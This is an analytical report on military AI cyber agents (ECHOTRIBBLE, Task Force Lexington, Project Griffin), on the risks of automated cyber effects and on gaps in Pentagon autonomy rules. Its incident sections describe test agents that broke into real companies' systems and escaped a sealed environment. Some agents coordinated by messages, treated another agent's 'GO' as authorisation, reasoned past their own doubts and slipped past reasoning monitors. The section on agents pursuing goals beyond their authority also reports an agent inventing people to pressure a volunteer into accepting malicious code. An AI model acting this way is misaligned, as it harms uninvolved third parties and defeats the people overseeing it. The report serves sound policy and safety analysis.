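The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. States keep their tools secret, and an investigator may be unable to tell from a damaged network whether a person or a program chose each step. Analysts understand Stuxnet's triggers so well because its later version spread worldwide and reached their laboratories. Langner thinks that without the later version, analysts might never have found the earlier one, which did not copy itself from computer to computer and was far harder to recognise as a weapon.

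## What are armed forces now doing with AI agents?

Most publicly known military AI agents defend the armed forces' own networks. The main exception is ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army plan for agents that would attack other people's networks. Almost all the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, who spoke about his agents at conferences in August and October 2026.

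Unlike the older automated systems in the previous section, today's agents usually use a large language model to choose their steps. This is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that can write code and operate other software.

| Programme | Purpose | Where the agents work | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Mainly offensive | Adversaries' networks | One bid chosen, contract to follow |
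| Task Force Lexington | Agents for a range of cyber jobs | A test environment, then the Army's own network | In daily use |
| Project Griffin | Defensive | The Army's own network | Pilot with two companies |

### ECHOTRIBBLE

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, revealed the plan's offensive purpose, using documents that Army Cyber Command had written for potential contractors. The agents would find their own way through a network, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A question-and-answer document describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and says neutralising could mean disabling a threat, temporarily or completely, or "deleting the threat from the target". The last phrase could mean sabotage, but it could also mean removing hostile software from somebody's computer, as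 DARPA's botnet agents were meant to do.

The Army runs the programme with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit that has put event pages and slides about it on its website. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses these to trace the programme's progress. People from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron, attended a first meeting in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June. Companies then submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented in early October, and the assessors picked one on 8 October. The center has not named the winner.

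The June slides scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But the contract had not yet been awarded in mid-October, so either work began before the competition ended or the prototype has been delayed, perhaps to spring 2027. Nobody had publicly reported a prototype by early December. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, thought it "not at all clear" that the Army had obtained any hacking tools from the project.

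In one example on the slides, the software arrives on a laptop, looks for other devices on the same network and makes a copy of itself for each type of device it finds. Stuxnet also copied itself, but every copy carried the same fixed instructions, which analysts could eventually read. Copies of an agent might behave differently on each device, so its makers would find it harder to predict what a thousand copies would do.

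The documents mention some limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog's summary of The Intercept's report, the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that set what to attack and where, and the agents would delete themselves when finished. But the documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior", and on its public page the center requires the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight".

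A trigger that names the target does not specify which machines an agent may pass through or change on the way. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked The Intercept whether an agent might go through an American water utility because the adversary had placed its control servers there, and take the utility down as well. William Marcellino of RAND worried that present AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. Both are describing the problem in the example of the radar in the refugee camp, where the approver never considered what was around the radar. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, called the project "incredibly dangerous". His opposition is less surprising than Anderson's more specific concern, because he founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

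The need for stealth makes supervision harder. Bot Mutiny reports that the agents would send as little as possible back to the Army and conceal whatever they had to send. Traffic to an outside address can give an intruder away, but limiting it leaves a supervisor "on the loop" with little to watch. An agent that rarely reports can really only be controlled in advance, through its instructions. Self-deletion removes the tool before the enemy can copy it, but may also remove the best record of what the agent did.

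The public documents do not show whether a person must confirm the target before an agent neutralises it, whether operators could recall copies that had already spread, or which units would receive the tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Safeguards may still exist, because a contract can add requirements that an early invitation to companies leaves out. However, DARPA told bidders for its botnet agents about such limits at the outset. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers would benefit from the same approach, since limits on movement are hard to add to software designed to move freely.

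### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on its own side's networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members led by a lieutenant colonel. Eubank revealed it in August. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that the task force took about 45 days to build agents that imitated how people work.

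The task force gives each agent a job that already exists in the cyber workforce. Some agents are data engineers, and others are host analysts, who examine individual computers for signs of an intruder. By August the command also had an agentic "red team", which simulates attacks to test friendly defences, and 17 "agentic mission elements" that searched the Pentagon's network every day. By October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that these agents first practise in a closed test environment and then move to the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

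One of the jobs is exploitation analyst. Exploitation is the groundwork for attacks as well as spying, so an agent with this training could help prepare an attack. Eubank has also said that his command uses AI to "operate, secure, defend and attack" networks. But the work he has described in detail takes place on American networks, and he has not claimed that an agent caused an effect in a foreign one.

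The task force has avoided the most advanced commercial models. Eubank cited poor governance of AI and the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies charge for a model's work. The Army's agents are difficult to assess from outside because published tests mostly cover the commercial models that the task force does not use.

### Eubank's account of oversight

Eubank says that his command treats each agent "just like a human operator". According to *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, an agent has a work role and a record of its qualifications. It trains to the Army's standard for people, then goes on a mission while a human watches. If it makes a mistake, its supervisors correct it and it retrains.

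A governance board inside Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. Eubank told the October conference that the command was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". For now, he says, humans carry all the risk and every task has a human in the loop. He said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". Nobody outside the command has published a check of that claim, and the agents had been working for about six months at most when he made it.

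It is unclear whether people approve every step, as "in the loop" implies. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the teams of agents checked in with human teams daily, and Eubank has described people as both "in and on the loop". He also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent would do about three months of human work between daily check-ins. A reviewer could examine the conclusions and perhaps a sample of the steps, but not every step.

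Periodic check-ins may be good enough for sorting data, where a mistake wastes some time and a later check can catch it. They would be a poor way to supervise attacks, because the router would already be off by the next check-in. Eubank did not say which task he was comparing or how well the agent did it, so his figure is better evidence of speed than of reliability.

The comparison with a human operator also has limits. A lieutenant who passes a qualification test has years of experience outside the test. Commanders have a fair idea of how a tired or overconfident lieutenant goes wrong, but much less experience of how agents fail. If the command runs many copies of one agent, they may all make the same mistake at once. Retraining can also change behaviour that the agent previously got right, so the Army would need to test the agent again after each round. It has not said whether it does.

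An agent's good record on the Army's own network would be weak grounds for trusting it on someone else's. On its own network, the Army can tell the agent which machines matter, restore any system the agent breaks and review the logs afterwards. It may be unable to do any of this in an enemy network. The governance board could reasonably let an agent block traffic alone after a few good months, but it would need quite different evidence before letting the same agent disable a foreign server.

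### Project Griffin

Project Griffin began with a war game early in 2026, in which the Army asked technology companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that 14 companies took part and that the exercise led to three defensive projects, including Griffin.

Griffin's agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to an intruder faster than a human analyst could. Their seven permitted functions range from temporarily blocking traffic to fixing weaknesses in software. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would work "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously".

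The requirements for Griffin are much more explicit about control than the public documents on ECHOTRIBBLE. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists several. The system must keep a complete record of every action. Administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds", the confidence level the software must reach before taking a given kind of action. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands already given.

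These controls suit a defender because the Army owns the network and can restore a connection that an agent cut by mistake. An attacker may be unable to undo the damage from an agent's mistake, and may not even learn of it. Copying Griffin's requirements into an offensive contract would therefore give less protection, though a complete record of actions would still help.

Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned that an adversary might attack the defensive agents themselves, and that having "a bunch of agents roaming around" would then make the network less safe. An intruder who took over an agent with permission to block traffic could use it to cut off the Army's own units.

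More than 100 companies applied. In late October the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for pilots worth $2.6 million in total, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. That is enough to test an idea but not to defend a worldwide network. The Army is also discussing a "risk continuum" policy, under which agents might operate with less human control in war than in peacetime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. A later section covers the existing rules on autonomy.

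### Cyber Command's budget

Cyber Command requested $138 million in fiscal 2027 for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort, up from $5 million in fiscal 2026, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

The increase looks so steep partly because the programme was new. The $5 million to start it was part of a $1.3 billion research request, and MeriTalk reports that the money would pay for trials of commercial AI and common standards for labelling data. Cyber Command does not expect the growth to continue. Breaking Defense (2026) reports planned figures of $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The command may want to buy equipment once and then run it cheaply, or it may expect to pay for AI from other budgets later.

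These sums are requests and may differ from what Congress approved. They also do not show how much would go to offensive agents. The budget documents stress processing large volumes of data, identifying malicious activity and responding to threats faster than people can, which are all useful for defence. In September 2026, when Cyber Command appointed a new chief AI officer, one of its officials told Matishak that "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". If so, a single budget line probably does not cover all of the work, and senior commanders may not have a full list of the agents their forces are running.

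### What agents can do in an intrusion

The best-known real case is a largely automated espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Intruders were using Anthropic's model, Claude, to break into other organisations. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes the campaign as the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The agent worked on several networks at once and got into more than one, using security-testing tools that anyone can obtain.

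Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it had about thirty targets. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people had made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. People chose the targets and kept the main decisions, so "autonomous" is a little too strong. Claude also made reasoning errors. The case shows that agents can do much of the work that comes before a cyber effect, but it is not an example of an agent causing one, because the intruders were stealing information.

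Experiments give a rough idea of how these abilities have developed. In tests from 2024 that Dotterrer and colleagues review, agents running on GPT-4, now a very old model, could exploit 87 per cent of a set of known software flaws when researchers supplied a description of each one. The same agents did badly with flaws they had no description of. Researchers later divided the job among several specialised agents, which had more success with unknown flaws.

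Other researchers tested agents on whole intrusions. The agents had to reproduce the stages of known breaches, from first entry to data theft, on a network of several machines. At first they needed special software to guide them from one stage to the next. Dotterrer and colleagues cite work Anthropic published in 2026 as evidence that leading models increasingly manage without it.

*AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had also found AI being used in real attacks to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. This is weaker evidence than the headline might suggest, because AI can contribute to every stage without one agent completing all of them alone.

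Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that agents still "fall short of the demands of real-world operations". That judgement may soon be out of date, given how much agents have improved since 2024. Agents from commercial laboratories have already entered outside organisations' systems without instructions to attack them, as the next section explains. But a military operation requires more than entry. Tests of simulated intrusions usually measure whether the agent reached its goal, whereas the lawyers who review a request to blind a radar also need to know what else the attack would affect.

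Dotterrer and colleagues also argue that agents currently favour attackers, because one person can launch an offensive agent with little equipment, while a defender has to fit agents into a large organisation and check that they work. This is true of a criminal or a careless state, but an armed force that checks its targets, consults its intelligence agencies and tries to spare civilians has to do much of the same kind of preparation as a defender before it attacks. The advantage is therefore likely to be smaller for more careful forces.

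### Agents in other armed forces

Much less information is public about comparable programmes abroad. The Chinese campaign is the strongest evidence that another state's operators have used agents against real targets, but it does not show whether the Chinese military has a programme like ECHOTRIBBLE. A speaker at a US Army panel said that Russia had in recent months begun using AI to scan Ukrainian networks for weaknesses, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's principal cyber advisor says cyber key to preparing for future fight*. Scanning is an early step, and ordinary automated software has done it for decades.

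The United States may look further ahead than it is because the Army advertises some of its projects to companies and its generals discuss them at trade conferences. A state that builds agents inside an intelligence agency would leave far less public evidence. American officials often say they must adopt agents because adversaries already have. Public evidence supports the claim that adversaries use agents for espionage, but there is hardly any evidence that they use them for military effects.

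### Could agents replace the specialists?

Agents matter for the spread of cyber capabilities because people who can build or adapt tools are scarce, as Neslony described. Eubank told DefenseScoop that creating and training agents was now the "fastest, easiest, smartest, best way to augment the workforce". In DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, a member of his command says that a defensive AI tool "empowers one analyst to act as many". Both men are describing their own projects, and neither gives a measured result. Army Cyber Command assures its staff that agents will not replace them.

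An agent might still do the work of a specialist the brigade lacks. In the radar example, it could map the network and adapt a tool to fit. A small team could then attempt an operation that today needs experts at Fort Meade. Spreading cyber effects to such units would also mean automating them, because the units could produce those effects only by leaving technical decisions to software.

This would also give agents to the people least able to check them. An expert at Fort Meade might notice that an agent had confused the radar's data link with a hospital's, but a brigade that relied on the agent because it had no such expert probably would not. The units with the most to gain from agents would therefore need the strictest limits on them.

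The counterargument is that a brigade lacks more than skill. An agent cannot enter a closed network until someone gets it there, perhaps by carrying an antenna within range. It has no information about the NSA's sources unless someone provides it, and the NSA may be unwilling to give a brigade's software information that it would not give the brigade's staff. The commander also still needs the authority to use the agent. On this view, agents would mostly help the central organisations that already have access, intelligence and authority.

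The argument is strong on intelligence and authority but weaker on access. If agents could find new ways into ordinary connected networks in hours, using one up would matter less, and there would be less reason to make every decision centrally. But defenders will use agents too, and projects like Griffin are meant to close those ways in just as quickly. It is too early to tell which side will gain more.

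Authority to use agents could also come after the technology is available, as the RAND study predicted in 2017. A commander who has a capable agent but no permission to use it has good reason to ask, and the agent's record in exercises would support the request. But success on the Army's practice networks would be little evidence of the risk to networks outside the Army.

Agents also need computing power, and Eubank said "we're never going to have" enough of it. The most capable models run in large data centres. A brigade could use one over a communications link, but the jamming that cuts a commander off from Fort Meade would probably cut off the agent too. The brigade could instead carry equipment that runs a smaller model, which would work without the link but would probably be less capable.

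## What can go wrong when effects are triggered automatically?

An automatic effect can hit the wrong target, spread beyond the right one, or come from software operating outside its instructions. Two automated systems can also trigger responses from each other. People make versions of all these mistakes, but software can repeat one many times before anyone notices.

### The wrong target

Suppose a state connects an attack detector to software that disrupts whatever computer an attack seems to come from, as the NSA reportedly planned to do with MonsterMind. On an ordinary day, the detector examines a million harmless events and ten hostile ones. It catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags one in ten thousand harmless events. These invented figures describe what sounds like a very good detector.

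Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless events. If it monitors 10 attacks and 1,000,000 harmless events, it raises on average 9.9 true alarms and 100 false ones. If every alarm triggers an automatic response, about 91 per cent of the responses are directed at somebody who did nothing. Harmless events outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. To reduce the share of mistaken responses to about half, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

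A second check can greatly reduce the share of mistaken responses, though the system will miss slightly more real attacks. Suppose the check confirms 99 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm, so only about 9 per cent of responses are mistaken.

This only works if the two checks are independent, meaning that a mistake by the first does not make a mistake by the second more likely. Suppose that 20 of the 100 false alarms have a cause that makes both checks fail, such as an out-of-date list of hostile addresses that both use. The second check passes all 20, plus 1 per cent of the other 80, or about 21 in total.

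| | One detector | Second, independent check | Second check, with 20 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Share of responses that are mistaken | 91% | 9% | 68% |

An adversary can create shared errors on purpose. Analysts infer an attack's origin from the internet address, the language settings in the code, the code's resemblance to earlier tools and the intruder's working hours. These clues are not independent, because the intruder controls all of them and can make them point to the same innocent country. Checking more clues of this kind would then only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. The table also understates the errors here, because it treats every true alarm as a correct response, even when a forged origin directs the response at the wrong party.

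Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forgery of this sort. Part of the file matched the tools of a North Korean group. About a month after the attack, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that this part did not fit the rest of the code and that someone had planted it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Software that retaliated on the first day's evidence might well have struck North Korea. A better second check would use evidence the attacker cannot plant, such as an intercepted message from the attacker's headquarters, but such evidence is scarce, secret and usually slow to arrive.

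Software can also pick the wrong target without enemy interference. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that agents had entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Some of these tests used exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which an agent had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The laboratories told the agents they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

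Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which the simulated target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching the target, found the real company instead and broke in. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) reported much the same mistake by one of its own models in an Irregular exercise.

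Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network could reach it. When Anthropic's researchers later re-ran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So a better description of the target might have prevented this incident, but so might a prompt to check whether the attack was authorised.

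### Spread beyond the target

NotPetya hit roughly its intended first target and then kept spreading. The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. On 27 June 2017 the malware began making its victims' computers unusable. It spread to other machines on the same network through a flaw in Windows and with passwords it collected on the way. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that March, but a single unpatched computer could hold passwords that gave the malware access to patched ones.

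The malware spread abroad through foreign companies that had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks at home. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million through a European subsidiary. Even Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, reported an attack. The commonly cited total of $10 billion is a US government estimate that a former White House official confirmed to Wired. The figure is rough because many victims never published their losses.

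ESET found that the attackers used their hidden access to M.E.Doc to collect each customer's Ukrainian company registration number, so they could tell exactly whose network they had entered. They could have used those numbers to limit the attack to a few victims, much as Stuxnet did nothing on computers without the right equipment. It isn't known whether they misjudged how far the software would spread or did not care. Once it was spreading on its own, they had no practical way to stop it.

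Software can spread without copying itself. In another of Irregular's exercises, a second Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, read a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name in the main public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to inspect them. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic says the model had not known the company existed.

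Even if a commander forbids an agent to copy itself, its effects could still spread, because other people's automated systems may fetch and run whatever it leaves in a public place. ECHOTRIBBLE's documents describe software that does copy itself, so it would need limits on both its copying and what it leaves in public places.

### Pursuing a goal outside its authority

In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, the agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which agents without internet access had to exploit software flaws. They got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages, left messages for one another there, and looked for answers elsewhere. In July, without being told to attack it, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts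 AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

They also gained nothing by it. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer they needed, but they had read online that the test would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check that.

The difficulty of the tasks seems to have been part of the cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A military agent told to disable a radar on a closed network could easily be in the same position. It would need an acceptable way to report that the job is impossible, and its makers would need evidence that it does so.

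In another episode, one agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that the task did not cover real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. But an armed force that lets agents act under standing permission will have to make sure they can tell a commander's order from another agent's suggestion or an order the enemy has planted.

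Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents within six weeks. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had been told that their environment was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then argued itself out of that concern. When researchers re-ran the test with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

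Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It found that the software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did better.

The failure at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several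 they could not, but did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet. A list of permitted networks, like the one in the earlier radar example, may not be enough if the agent treats everything between those networks as a tool.

Other laboratories had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as blaming the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, relays a report that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and withdrew each time after it identified them as real. The withdrawals are encouraging, but an Anthropic research model also stopped after it identified its target as real, then continued in most re-runs of that test.

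Several of these incidents go back to one contractor's misconfiguration, so the laboratories do not each provide separate confirmation. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four. The rate in AISI's test was much higher, about 8 per cent of runs, but that was a single evaluation, and errors made some of its tasks harder than intended.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. This is less reassuring for armed forces, because an offensive military agent would have instructions to attack and its operators would have to remove any safeguard that blocks attacks. It would be much more like the agents in these tests than like an office assistant. Newer models do seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident,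 that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the later models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour outside one is hard to predict.

### Two automated systems provoking each other

State A's software might detect probing from a server in state B and disrupt the server. B's software might then register the disruption as an attack and disrupt something in A, prompting A's software to respond. The two states would be exchanging attacks without either government having decided to fight. Wilson and Donnelly call conflicts that move too fast for people to oversee "flash wars."

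The length of such an exchange depends on how likely each response is to provoke another. If that probability is *p*, a single mistaken response starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − *p*) responses, including the first. At a probability of 0.2, the average is 1.25, and most chains end after the first response. At 0.9, the average is ten, so the detector with 100 false alarms a day would set off about a thousand responses a day. At 1, the exchange continues until something outside it intervenes.

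This model is very simple. In a real exchange, responses might grow stronger over time, or the two sides might run out of ways to hurt each other. Serious effects use up access that took months to build, so two automated systems would probably exchange mostly effects that need little preparation, such as floods of traffic, unless their owners had equipped them with more serious ones.

The closest real example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. According to the official investigation, automated traders passed more than 27,000 futures contracts among themselves in fourteen seconds while their combined holdings barely changed. A five-second pause in trading at the Chicago exchange helped stop the fall. Wilson and Donnelly recommend similar "circuit breakers" for autonomous cyber systems.

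The Chicago exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, but no one can impose a pause on two hostile states. A pause by one side may be enough. If state A's software stops striking back, state B's software has nothing left to respond to, and A can keep blocking traffic on its own networks in the meantime. The pause fails only if B was really attacking, and A then still has time to decide on a response.

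Researchers have had language models play national leaders in war games to test whether software that can reason about the other side would be more careful. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and easily swayed by the scenario's wording.

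Payne's own study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model led a nuclear-armed state in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, said what they intended to do, and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from what they had said. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

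Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

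The accidents in the game are more relevant to automated cyber effects. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a player's already extreme choice. Two automated cyber systems would have the same problem, because the side that receives a mistaken response would see only the damage and couldn't tell that it was a mistake.

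These games are weak evidence about cyber conflict. The models were playing for territory in a fictional nuclear crisis, with nothing at stake, and may have treated it as a contest to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a newer test of language models, also concerns nuclear escalation. A simple automatic counterattack follows a rule set by its owners and does not reason about credibility. But the games do give armed forces a reason not to expect restraint if they replace such a rule with a language model.

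People have shown considerable restraint in real cyber conflict. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, mostly with mild effects. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks, even when they thought the harm was comparable. Leaders have also used cyber operations as a milder alternative to military force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike on Iran, but a Cyber Command operation against Iranian computers reportedly went ahead. An exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas's cyber operatives, but the two sides were already exchanging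 fire.

This record suggests that *p* in the simple model is low when people decide. Some of the reasons would still apply if effects were triggered automatically. Most cyber effects are temporary and limited however they are triggered, and the public would probably still be less angry about a disabled server than about a soldier's death. Other reasons depend on human decisions. Governments often take weeks to work out who attacked them and sometimes decide to say nothing, whereas software with a rule to strike back would respond without that delay or the option of staying silent.

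The record is therefore better evidence about whether a cyber exchange would turn into a shooting war than about how long the exchange would last. People would still decide whether to launch missiles, but they might have to do so after several hundred automatic strikes, with one or two hospitals among the victims and poor information about which side started it. There is no historical case of people making that decision under such conditions, so we can't judge how restrained they would be.

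### When waiting does the damage

Requiring a person to make every decision can also cause harm because of the delay. Wired reported that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. No analyst could have read the alert, consulted a manager and disconnected the affected machines in that time.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that this is becoming normal. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028, but this is an extrapolation and deserves less weight than the record so far. If a person takes an afternoon to review a repair, an attacker may exploit the flaw first.

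The article also argues that a reviewer who cannot check the software's work in the time available is only approving it, so the review slows the defender down without providing protection. The article gives the example of a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China, often without understanding them.

Both arguments are persuasive for repairs and for blocking traffic on the defender's own network. They do much less to justify an automatic counterattack, because striking back rarely saves the network. The Ukrainian bank needed to disconnect its computers within seconds, but it did not need to disable a server in Moscow that quickly. The article distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects, and objects to a single rule for all of them.

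OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face incident. Its agents had been active on Hugging Face's systems for more than a week before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to them. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers the most severe kind of monitoring alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut such activity down automatically. A false alarm would then interrupt some research, whereas a delay could let agents spread further. In July, the agents needed only about a day to get from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers.

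## Which rules require human judgment over automated cyber effects?

No published American rule clearly requires a person to exercise judgment over an automated cyber effect. The closest is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), excludes autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities".

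Some exclusion makes sense because firewalls routinely act without human input, and requiring three senior officials to approve each firewall would be impractical. However, the wording does not distinguish between a tool that blocks traffic on the Army's own network and one that disables a server abroad.

### What the exclusion removes

Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that chooses which radars to bomb. Under the 2023 directive, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before troops receive it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must give a second approval. The drone has to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator. Testers have to test it against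 an adversary who adapts, and operators need a clear way to switch its functions off. If the maker later changes the algorithms or the kinds of target so much that the drone goes beyond what the officials approved, they have to review it again.

The directive requires none of this for an autonomous cyber tool that blinds the same radars. For AI agents, the lack of a repeat review may matter most, because the Army retrains its agents after mistakes and General Eubank wants to loosen their limits over time.

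Still, the directive would give limited protection, because "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on recent defence acts, cites a government analyst who reads the directive's wording as not requiring manual control. On her reading, someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. An officer could probably meet that standard by studying a radar's network and then planting a tool that acts when the radar tracks an aircraft. The standard would be much harder to meet with an automatic counterattack, because nobody can assess the surroundings of a target that has not appeared yet.

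Even if the exclusion ended, some cyber effects would not go before senior officials, because the Department of Defense exempts from senior review any autonomous weapon that applies "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". The 2012 version of the policy gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, and interrupting a radar's data feed looks very similar. The designers of a tool that did this would have to follow the rules on human judgment and testing, but would not need the under secretaries' review. Software that breaks centrifuges would be harder to classify, since it physically destroys equipment without using explosives.

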